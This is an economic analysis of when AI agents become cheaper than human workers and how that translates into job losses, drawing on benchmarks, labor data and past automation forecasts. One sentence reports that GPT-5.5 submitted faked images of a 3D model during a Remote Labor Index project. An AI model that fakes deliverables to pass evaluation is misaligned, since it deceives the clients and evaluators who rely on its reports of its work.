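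The researchers chose a threshold for each agent using half the cases and tested it on the other half. When 76% reliability was required, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's, although the two agents were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%). Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. If running either agent costs $3 and a human review costs $100, an audit costs about $42 with GPT-5.4 and $33 with Sonnet 5. Two agents with the same benchmark score and token price can therefore have different break-even dates.

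Some agents gave too little information to separate the cases that needed human review from those that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only policy that qualified sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 needed review of 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the estimate was too uncertain to show that it met the target.

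Higher reliability can cost much more. When 85% reliability was required, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of cases, which removes nearly all of the saving. But this result depends heavily on two of the researchers' choices. They assumed human reviewers would be right 90% of the time, without having anyone review the cases, and they added a five-point safety margin to the target. A target of 85% therefore meant aiming for 90%, the most their assumed reviewers could achieve. With better reviewers, the agents could have handled more of the work.

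### Which costs can fall like the price of solar modules

Running a model has the features that made solar modules cheap. A developer sells the same model to millions of customers, and a more efficient version can reach all of them within days. Integration is more like nuclear construction, because much of the work differs between firms. Someone has to give the agent access to the right records, write down rules that the staff know by heart, and change the connection when the firm changes its software.

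The geothermal study described earlier relied on the same distinction, because simple, standardized parts usually get cheaper faster than complex, customized ones. The gap grows with production. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of solar modules by 25% and the cost of most other parts of a large solar plant by 10%, ten doublings would make the modules 94% cheaper and the other parts 65% cheaper. The costs of selling, permitting and installing rooftop solar have also fallen more slowly than panel prices.

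By this reasoning, connecting an agent to a widely used accounting program should get cheaper quickly, because the program's maker can build one connection for all its customers. Connecting it to a warehouse system that a firm's own staff wrote twenty years ago may get cheaper only slowly. The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. Programmers can undo a bad software connection far more easily than builders can move a pipe through finished concrete. Agents can also do some of their own integration, which has no parallel in reactor construction.

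Checking is harder to classify, because its cost depends on how reliable the agent is. Lijo models a worker who searches a draft for an error and stops when further searching is no longer worth the time. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to correct if the worker misses it. The best time to spend checking is about 18 minutes if 30% of drafts contain an error, and 6 minutes if 3% do. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, checking isn't worth the time.

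In this model, making the agent ten times more reliable cuts checking time by two-thirds, and another tenfold improvement eliminates it. The exact times depend on how the worker searches and change under other plausible assumptions. But the model gives a reason to expect checking costs to fall unevenly, with a sudden drop when firms decide they can stop checking.

A firm first needs evidence that it is safe to stop checking. Lijo calculates that establishing an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence takes 352 consecutive drafts, all checked and found free of errors. The accounting firm in the bookkeeping example does 240 reconciliations a year for its twenty clients, so it would need almost a year and a half. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model, and Chatrath and colleagues call for a new test after any material change to an agent or its tools. Rapid improvement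 can therefore prolong checking, much as design changes kept reactor builders from benefiting from repetition. A software company could reach 352 drafts in a day by pooling its customers' results, if their accounts were similar enough.

### What slow-falling costs do to a forecast

An invented example shows how much it matters that some costs fall faster than others. Suppose an agent costs $10 per task to run, $40 to check and $60 to integrate, with the integration cost spread over all the tasks it does. The total is $110 per task, leaving out failures. Suppose also that the running cost falls fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for a fixed level of capability, while the other costs fall by 10% a year.

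After one year the task costs $2 + $36 + $54 = $92. After two years it costs $0.40 + $32.40 + $48.60, or about $81. The running cost has fallen by 96% but the total by only 26%. A forecaster who applied the fivefold fall to the whole $110 would predict $22 after one year and $4.40 after two.

If a person does the task for $60, the break-even date depends on which costs fall quickly:

| Costs that fall fivefold a year | Total after one year | Total after two years | First year below $60 |
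|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $92 | $81 | Year 5 |
| Running cost and checking | $64 | $51 | Year 2 |
| All three | $22 | $4.40 | Year 1 |

When running costs are this low, making tokens free would barely change the dates in the first two rows. Even if tokens were free from the start, the agent in the first row would still cost more than $60 until year 5. Most of the remaining cost is integration, so the largest gains would come from making connections cheaper or using each one for more tasks.

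Using the full deployment cost instead of token prices only partly solves the problem. If the same rates had applied in the past, the total would have been about $373 two years ago and $161 last year. A forecaster who measured every cost correctly would see the total fall by an average of 46% a year and, extending that trend, predict about $60 next year and $32 the year after. The actual totals would be $92 and $81. The total flattens for the same reason as in the earlier example of solar equipment and installation, and extrapolating each component separately would again avoid the mistake. But firms rarely publish what they spend on checking and integration.

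### Whether agents can check and integrate their own work

The second row of the table assumes that checking gets cheaper as fast as running the agent does. That could happen if agents took over the checking. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents already do some of the assessment and revision that people used to do. Software suits this well because a program can test the result. Repeating a test costs almost nothing, although someone still has to make sure it covers what the customer wants.

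Simple instructions can also improve agents' checks of their own work. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. The instructions eliminated the stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and experts preferred its work five percentage points more often. That is a useful gain for a few paragraphs of instructions, but 64% of the model's slide presentations still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

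The agents in the July 2026 update of the Remote Labor Index worked with a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the client's instructions and sending the work back for correction. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety found that this turned extra spending into better work. But when the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with AI judges, the judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

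The judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so they could help a firm choose between agents, but not decide which results to accept. If a judge approves two or three times as many projects as a client would, more than half of the approved work is unacceptable, so the firm still needs a person to check it. AI judges probably do better on simpler work. On GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%).

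Lijo tested an AI reviewer on a narrower task with exact answers. One model wrote short briefs containing nine figures from company filings, Lijo planted errors in some of the briefs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided how many figures to look up. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the reviewer knew this, it let no wrong figures through. When it was wrongly told that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help much.

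The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so it was able to do the job. It failed because it had the wrong information about when to look. The whole experiment, more than 500 sessions, would have cost about $9 at list prices, so a firm could afford to have such a reviewer check every figure. For work that a reviewer can compare with a reliable source, such as reconciling a ledger with a bank statement, it seems plausible that checking costs will fall fivefold a year, at least for a few years. For architecture or 3D design, the overgenerous judges are a reason to expect these costs to fall more slowly.

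There is much less evidence on integration, because these tests mostly leave it out. GDPval excludes tasks that need a firm's proprietary software, personal data or conversations with colleagues. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In a firm, someone has to supply that context or give the agent a way to find it.

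Agents' skill at programming is a good reason to expect integration costs to fall by more than 10% a year where the main obstacle is writing software, but a weaker one where the obstacle is getting permission to use medical records or finding out which of two conflicting customer lists is correct. To estimate the rate of decline, researchers would need to record what the same firms spend on connecting each new generation of agents.

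## From cheaper agents to fewer jobs

Suppose an accounting firm has passed the break-even date for using an agent to reconcile its clients' accounts. Whether anyone loses a job depends on what else the firm's bookkeepers do, how it organizes its work, what its contracts allow and whether lower fees bring in more clients. Employers also sometimes cut jobs before break-even, when the technology can't yet replace the people doing them. According to *Where will call center workers go*, a few well-known companies let their call center staff go and rehired them shortly afterwards.

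### Tasks that still need a person

In the earlier bookkeeping example, checking and redoing the agent's work takes an average of 42 minutes, against two hours to reconcile the accounts by hand, so the agent saves 65% of the time. If reconciliation fills 40% of a bookkeeper's week, and the rest goes on work such as chasing unpaid invoices and answering clients' questions, the agent saves

0.40 × 0.65 = 26%

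of the week, or about ten hours. A firm with one bookkeeper now has a bookkeeper with ten spare hours. A firm with four has enough work for 2.96 people, so it could manage with three.

A perfect agent that needed no checking would save the full 40%. The firm with four bookkeepers would then need 2.4, so it would still have to employ three unless one worked part-time. A firm with 100 bookkeepers could go down to 74 with the imperfect agent and 60 with the perfect one. Further improvements in reconciliation couldn't reduce that number, because the other tasks would still require 60 bookkeepers.

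In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the labor economist Bharat Chandar calls such tasks "weak links". He says that they and new kinds of work kept up the demand for labor through earlier waves of automation. He also notes that most households need a wage to live on, so people who lose one kind of work usually look for another. Automation may therefore lower pay or shorten hours but change the number of people employed very little.

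Agents can also create a bottleneck of their own. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that has rebuilt much of its work around agents. By August 2026 its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and the company was producing more code per person and more sales per salesperson. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and the whole week if the agents' output doubled. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is new work.

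Agents account for six-sevenths of the combined hours at Anthropic, but the company is still hiring. A smaller share of its technical hires are now junior. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents and its business has grown very quickly. A firm with a fixed amount of work might have used the same agents to reduce its staff.

### Electric motors and factory buildings

Factory electrification is the usual example of a long delay between the arrival of a cheaper technology and its full effect. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by 1920.

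In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

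The economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* made this example famous, thought much of the delay was rational. Owners had little reason to tear down a factory they had already paid for while it still worked. Growing industries that needed new buildings anyway switched sooner. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

Someone studying electric motors in factories in 1900 would have compared their cost with that of steam engines and found a modest saving. That estimate could have been right for every factory studied and still missed most of electricity's eventual effects.

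Firms that use AI now describe something similar. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. The interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. They reported few layoffs but reduced hiring. All 58 companies were paying Anthropic customers, so they probably had better experiences with AI than most firms.

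Software should spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm can try an agent on the computers it already owns without rebuilding its premises. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training. Electricity reached farm households more than 30 years after it reached cities, and personal computers took about 20 years to go from early adopters to most American homes. In two years, AI reached a level of use that the internet took about five years to reach. By 2025, 40% of US employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023.

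But a Census Bureau survey found that only 9.7% of US firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from 3.7% two years earlier. Employees can start using a chatbot on their own, while a firm that wants an agent to handle orders has to decide who will correct the agent's mistakes and what the order clerks will do instead. Adoption by firms has been much slower, and the comparison with electricity fits it better.

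### Was price holding businesses back?

Appel and colleagues analyzed a million August 2025 records from business customers who connect Claude to their own software and pay by the token. These businesses used Claude more for expensive tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if running cost were the main obstacle to automation. Computing and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50% more than sales tasks but dominated usage.

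Expensive tasks may also be the ones that Claude does best or that save a firm the most money. To partly account for this, the researchers compared tasks within the same broad occupational category and adjusted for how people worked with Claude on them. In this comparison, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use, so making a task 10% cheaper would raise its use by only about 3%. If the same relationship held for large changes, cutting the price to a tenth would not quite double usage.

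This is fairly good evidence that token prices were not the main limit for firms already using AI, but weaker evidence about other firms. The data cover only existing customers, so they leave out any firm that found the model too expensive to use. The researchers also compared different tasks at one point in time and did not follow the same task through a price cut. They measured only running costs, so checking and integration could still be major obstacles.

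In fact they found signs of an integration problem. Businesses had to give Claude much more information to get longer and more complex work out of it. Tasks with ten times as much input had only about 2.4 times as much output. Most of the information needed for a programming task is already in one place, the firm's code. But a model planning how to sell to an important customer might need information that only the sales staff have and that nobody has written down.

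About 77% of the business use was automation, mostly handing the model a complete task, compared with about half of the use on Anthropic's chat service. These are shares of exchanges with the model, not of jobs, so a firm that has automated the first draft of every customer email may still employ as many people as before.

Later editions suggest that businesses used AI more heavily for tasks where it was already common before extending it to others. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that business use had become more concentrated in the most common tasks between August and November 2025. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was still moving from chat, where people work alongside the model, to more automated business systems. A top-down model in which falling prices spread AI evenly across the economy would not have predicted this pattern.

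### Contracts, laws and new competitors

A contract can make automation unprofitable for the company best placed to do it. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study in which AI assistance let customer support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. At that rate, a call center needs 13% fewer hours to do the same work. If its client pays by the hour, its revenue also falls by 13%. If the client pays for each resolved issue, revenue stays the same and the wage bill falls by up to 13%.

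*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that clients of outsourcing firms increasingly pay for results instead of hours. This shift can lead to job cuts even if the technology and its price stay the same. It can also happen all at once for a given call center, when a contract comes up for renewal.

Laws can delay displacement for longer. As Tawil notes, some regulations protect licensed professionals, and people will still need to verify what AI produces in law, medicine and finance. Firms in these fields might still hire fewer junior staff, because the license protects the lawyer who signs the document but not the trainee who would have drafted it.

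New competitors work in the opposite direction, because a firm built around agents has no old workflow to take apart and no staff to reassign. Tawil reports that people who expect rapid job losses worry that competition from such firms will speed up layoffs. Suppose a new accounting firm with two bookkeepers and many agents charges half the usual fee. An older firm may lose its clients and lay off its bookkeepers, even if an agent would never have paid for itself there. A study of the older firm's costs would correctly find that it had no reason to automate, but would not account for layoffs caused by the new competitor.

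### When a cheaper service attracts more customers

Employment depends on how much labor each unit of work takes and how much work customers want:

change in employment = labor per unit × quantity

where each term on the right is the new level divided by the old one. In the bookkeeping example, labor per client falls to 0.74 of its old level. If lower fees bring in 20% more clients, employment is 0.74 × 1.20 = 0.89 of what it was, a fall of 11%. The firm needs 35% more clients to keep all its bookkeepers, and if it gains 50% it has to hire.

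When demand hardly responds to price, automation eliminates jobs. Tawil's example is a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Automatic checkout doesn't lead shoppers to buy more groceries, so the shop ends up with three fewer jobs.

Call centers look similar. *Where will call center workers go* describes customer support as a "lump of calls to answer", where people charge $2 to $10 a call and AI agents are expected to cost pennies. But even if the world makes a fixed number of calls, any one country can win a larger share of them. Economists who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that AI may be helping offshore call centers do this by making it easier to trade labor across language barriers. An earlier AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. AI could therefore create jobs at a call center in Manila while destroying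 them at one in Ohio, and a study of either would give a misleading picture of the whole industry.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the payroll company ADP, which handles pay for one in six US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations remained stable.

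The gap has since grown. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) put it at 19%, up from 15% a year earlier by the same measure. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Together these changes produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, not from lost jobs. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group, which widens the gap even though the graduate has a job.

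Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving. Hiring less can shrink a workforce quickly. A firm that loses 15% of its staff each year and replaces nobody will be 39% smaller after three years, without any layoffs. Hiring less also protects existing staff, which may partly explain why experienced workers have done better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favor another explanation, that AI is good at using written knowledge, such as the contents of textbooks, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned in practice.

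The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computing occupations, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, which explanations based on interest rates or remote work would not predict. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Estimates that allow for firms' overall hiring now vary more with the choice of statistical method, which is a weakness because the original 16% was such an estimate.

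The results of other studies differ. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one that associated AI with rising employment across whole sectors. It also cites a study by Tucker that found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment, some of the trends in Tucker's data may have begun before then.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment in the US government's monthly household survey. They expected any damage to show up in the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was in wide use. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking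 for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate showed no significant increase either.

Both teams could be right. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer lowers the number of programmers in the payroll study but still counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's survey data. The payroll study is more useful for testing whether employers need fewer people for certain work, which is what displacement means here, and Fairlie and Wu's study for testing whether those people end up without jobs. So far there is moderate evidence of displacement in some entry-level work and little evidence that it has raised unemployment.

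Differences between whole occupations are much smaller. Richardson, of ADP's research institute, reports that between June 2025 and June 2026 employment fell 0.2% in highly exposed occupations and rose 0.6% in the least exposed.

### Call centers around the world

Call centers show some of the clearest signs of displacement, because much of the work is talking or typing and the savings from automating it are easy to calculate. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at the end of each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009, and the latest drop was the steepest.

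The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment grew in step with other office work until the release of ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. That makes a general economic slowdown a poor explanation, though it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as customers solving more problems on websites.

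A fall of 5.3% in under three years is also very small compared with the difference between $2 and a few cents per call. Anyone who forecast displacement from that difference would have expected most of these jobs to be gone. *Where will call center workers go* attributes the small fall to the technology's shortcomings and customers' strong preference for talking to a person. If so, calls handled by AI were never equivalent to calls handled by people, and the true break-even date was later than the prices suggested.

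In the Philippines, the industry is still growing. Contact centers and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to an industry association cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). This growth is compatible with the worldwide decline in Revelio's data if companies are moving work there from richer countries. It also came before the steepest part of the decline.

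In July 2026, the industry's main association cut its 2028 employment target for the wider outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, according to Ammachchi. The low end is below the 1.9 million employed in 2025. The Straits Times argues that the cut partly corrects a target that was always too ambitious, since reaching it would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year. The association expects revenue to grow by 5.3% in 2026 and employment by 3.6%, so revenue per worker would rise by only 1.6%. Inflation alone could explain that rise, so these figures are weak evidence of automation.

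Proposed US restrictions on offshore call centers could also slow Philippine hiring, even before any becomes law. In Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000 jobs. The Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) reports that the head of the industry's association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers. Without that explanation, the job losses would look like stronger evidence of AI displacement than those in any other country.

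### Which delays each method can include

A simple calculation shows how much the delay after break-even matters. Suppose agents have become worthwhile for every firm in an industry, and a firm that reorganizes around them needs 40% less labor for the same output. Each year, some of the firms that haven't yet reorganized do so. After five years, employment has changed as follows:

| Firms reorganizing each year | No growth in output | Output grows 4% a year |
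|---|---|---|
| 10% of those remaining | −16% | +2% |
| 30% of those remaining | −33% | −19% |

The break-even date is the same in all four cases. When reorganization is slow and demand is growing, the industry employs more people five years after that date than before it.

A top-down model can include both the speed of reorganization and the growth in demand as parameters. The model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, for example, treats each job as a bundle of tasks and has separate inputs for how capable AI becomes and how extensively the economy uses it, so a modeller can delay adoption without assuming that AI is less capable. GATE's optional frictions, by contrast, mostly concern investment and whether workers can change tasks. Modellers can also represent a slow-changing law or a long contract as a lower rate of adoption, but they still have to decide what that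 rate should be. The history of electricity suggests that adoption takes decades, while the spread of chatbots suggests a few years, and the choice between them can affect the results more than anything else in the model.

A bottom-up estimate captures some of the obstacles better than a top-down one. Someone who has watched bookkeepers work knows which tasks still need a person, how long checking takes and whether the client pays by the hour. But such an estimate usually compares an agent with a person doing the same task in the same firm, so it assumes that work stays organized as it is now. It leaves out the time a firm needs to reorganize, which makes displacement look too early. It also leaves out the savings from reorganizing and competition from new firms that have nothing to reorganize, which makes the eventual displacement look too small. Extra demand, however, reduces displacement.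 These factors change the amount of displacement as well as its timing, so a forecaster cannot correct for all of them by adding a few years to the break-even date.

Better data on reorganization would help both methods. In its survey, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The question doesn't distinguish a firm that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot from one that has handed its entire order desk to agents, since both can answer yes.

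## How past forecasts of automation have scored

The records for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants test cost forecasts, not job forecasts. The closest historical test for jobs starts with *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) started from the same expert judgments but estimated 9%.

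### How the same judgments gave 47% and 9%

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read each occupation's description in the O\*NET catalogue and labelled it 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it and 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model linking these labels to nine O\*NET scores for abilities and conditions that computers found difficult, such as originality, persuasion and cramped workspaces. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation above 70% as high risk.

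To check the model, they fitted it to half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half. It scored almost 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is good evidence that the experts labelled the occupations consistently, but it can't show that they were right about what computers could do.

Arntz and colleagues objected that people in the same occupation do different work. They matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to American workers in an international survey of adult skills. They then estimated how the probability varied with the tasks each worker reported, and with education, pay and other characteristics. This gave each worker a separate probability. They kept the 70% threshold, and only 9% of workers were above it.

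The change matters for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, for example. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% chance of being automatable, so all of these clerks counted as high risk. But according to a survey that Arntz and colleagues cite, only 24% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne put at 92%, the share is 4%.

The threshold exaggerates the difference between the two results. Suppose 100 bookkeepers all start at 98%, and a closer look at their tasks leaves 24 of them there and moves the other 76 to 60%. The number at high risk drops from 100 to 24, but the average probability only drops from 98% to 69%. Some of the fall to 9% may also be a statistical effect. A regression that fits imperfectly gives predictions that are less spread out than the original data, which by itself moves people out of the extreme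 categories. The survey's occupational codes were also coarse, so each worker could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and the 9% is therefore a useful but imprecise correction.

The choice of method mattered just as much in Germany. One study applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly to German occupations and estimated that 59% of jobs were at risk, while Arntz and colleagues estimated 12%. A later task-based OECD estimate, which Hyee describes, put 14% of jobs at high risk across countries and 10% in the United States.

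All of these numbers concern the capability date. Frey and Osborne gave the time frame as "perhaps a decade or two", which runs to about 2033. They left out wages, the price of equipment and regulation, and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. But they also wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so some readers understandably took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. Arntz and colleagues warned that their 9% was not a forecast of job losses either, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks and new technology creates other jobs.

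### What happened to the jobs at risk

By 2019 there was no sign of mass displacement. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) followed 38 groups of occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower growth. However, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half.

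This tests the OECD's 14% estimate, not the 47% or the 9%, although all three derive from Frey and Osborne's expert labels. The OECD calls its risk estimates good predictors of employment growth. They ranked broad groups well, since employment growth was much lower in the riskier half, but they were unreliable for single occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, with about 50% of their jobs in the high-risk category, yet their employment grew second-fastest. Employment in the riskier half as a whole did not fall, so reading "high risk" as a prediction of decline would have been wrong.

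The results are equally mixed for the workers Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace first, in transport, offices and factories. Employment fell by 13.5% in a miscellaneous group of clerical jobs, the largest drop of any occupation, and it also fell among metalworkers and printers. But employment of general office clerks and assemblers grew faster than average, and the number of drivers rose. The period included the recovery from the financial crisis and ended before chatbots, so this record is weak evidence of what AI agents will do.

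Official employment projections are a fairer test of displacement forecasts because they do predict the number of jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation partly from past staffing patterns. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that the bureau often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The bureau projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. The bureau also expected retail sales employment to be stable, but it fell after 2014. The errors were largest where technology was changing the work, which suggests that past staffing may be a poor basis for forecasting displacement by AI.

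### Radiologists and taxi drivers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, lists this one as missed.

Hinton had combined a capability forecast with a displacement forecast. Software that reads a scan better than a radiologist takes over one of the radiologist's tasks. Someone still has to decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the result with other doctors and take legal responsibility for it. A hospital would also need many such systems to cover all the kinds of scan that one radiologist reads. Hinton's advice could still have been wrong even if progress on image benchmarks had been exactly as fast as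 he expected.

Following Hinton's advice would have been harmful. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2021. If 3% of radiologists retired each year after that, there would now be 14% fewer of them. A forecaster who gives career advice needs to know when AI will displace workers, but Hinton had evidence only about what AI could do.

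The gap between capability and displacement is easier to see in driverless cars than in radiology software, though the cars have taken longer to arrive. Frey and Osborne put most transport and logistics workers in the first wave of automation, partly because sensors were getting cheaper. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the capability exists, at least on the streets where the companies operate. Whether a driverless taxi is cheaper per mile than one with a driver depends heavily on how busy the car is.

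In an invented example, a driver costs $30 an hour and covers 15 paid miles in that time, or $2 a mile. A driverless car saves that $2, but its sensors, computers, remote staff and depot add $40,000 a year. At 40,000 paid miles a year, the additions cost $1 a mile and the company saves money, but at 15,000 they cost $2.67 a mile and a driver would be cheaper. The same car could therefore be past its break-even date in the center of a large city but far from it in a small town, much as the accounting agent paid off for a firm with twenty clients but not for a firm with one.

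Even if driverless taxis were cheaper everywhere than taxis with drivers, they would not displace most of the people Frey and Osborne counted. Many of them drive trucks and delivery vans, and often also load, unload and deal with customers. The OECD data end in 2019, too early to show any effect of driverless taxis on drivers' jobs.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated what AI systems can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six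 to 18 months.

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Frey and Osborne had also considered mathematicians safe from automation, reasoning that developing new principles takes creative intelligence. They were wrong about how soon computers could do this, though solving a problem doesn't show that fewer mathematicians are needed.

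Todd gives two reasons for his errors, both about extrapolating trends. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Second, he misread low benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, comparable to a rise from 10% to 20% rather than 12%. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

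Other forecasters got the same benchmark right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median forecast for a test of simple computer use was 60%, and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, although these forecasts were also too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI experts' predictions for 32 milestones, taken from an older survey, with progress six years later, and judged them about right overall.

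The best-known aggressive forecast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February, and raised this to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, though the result was unfavorable to it. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if this is right, AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore have gone from too fast to too slow in nine months, partly because the two assessments checked different predictions.

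Cotra, who works at METR, scored her own forecast in March 2026, seven weeks after making it. In January the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Two doublings a year, slightly faster than the long-run trend, would have raised the horizon to 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up, she guessed 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low, and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

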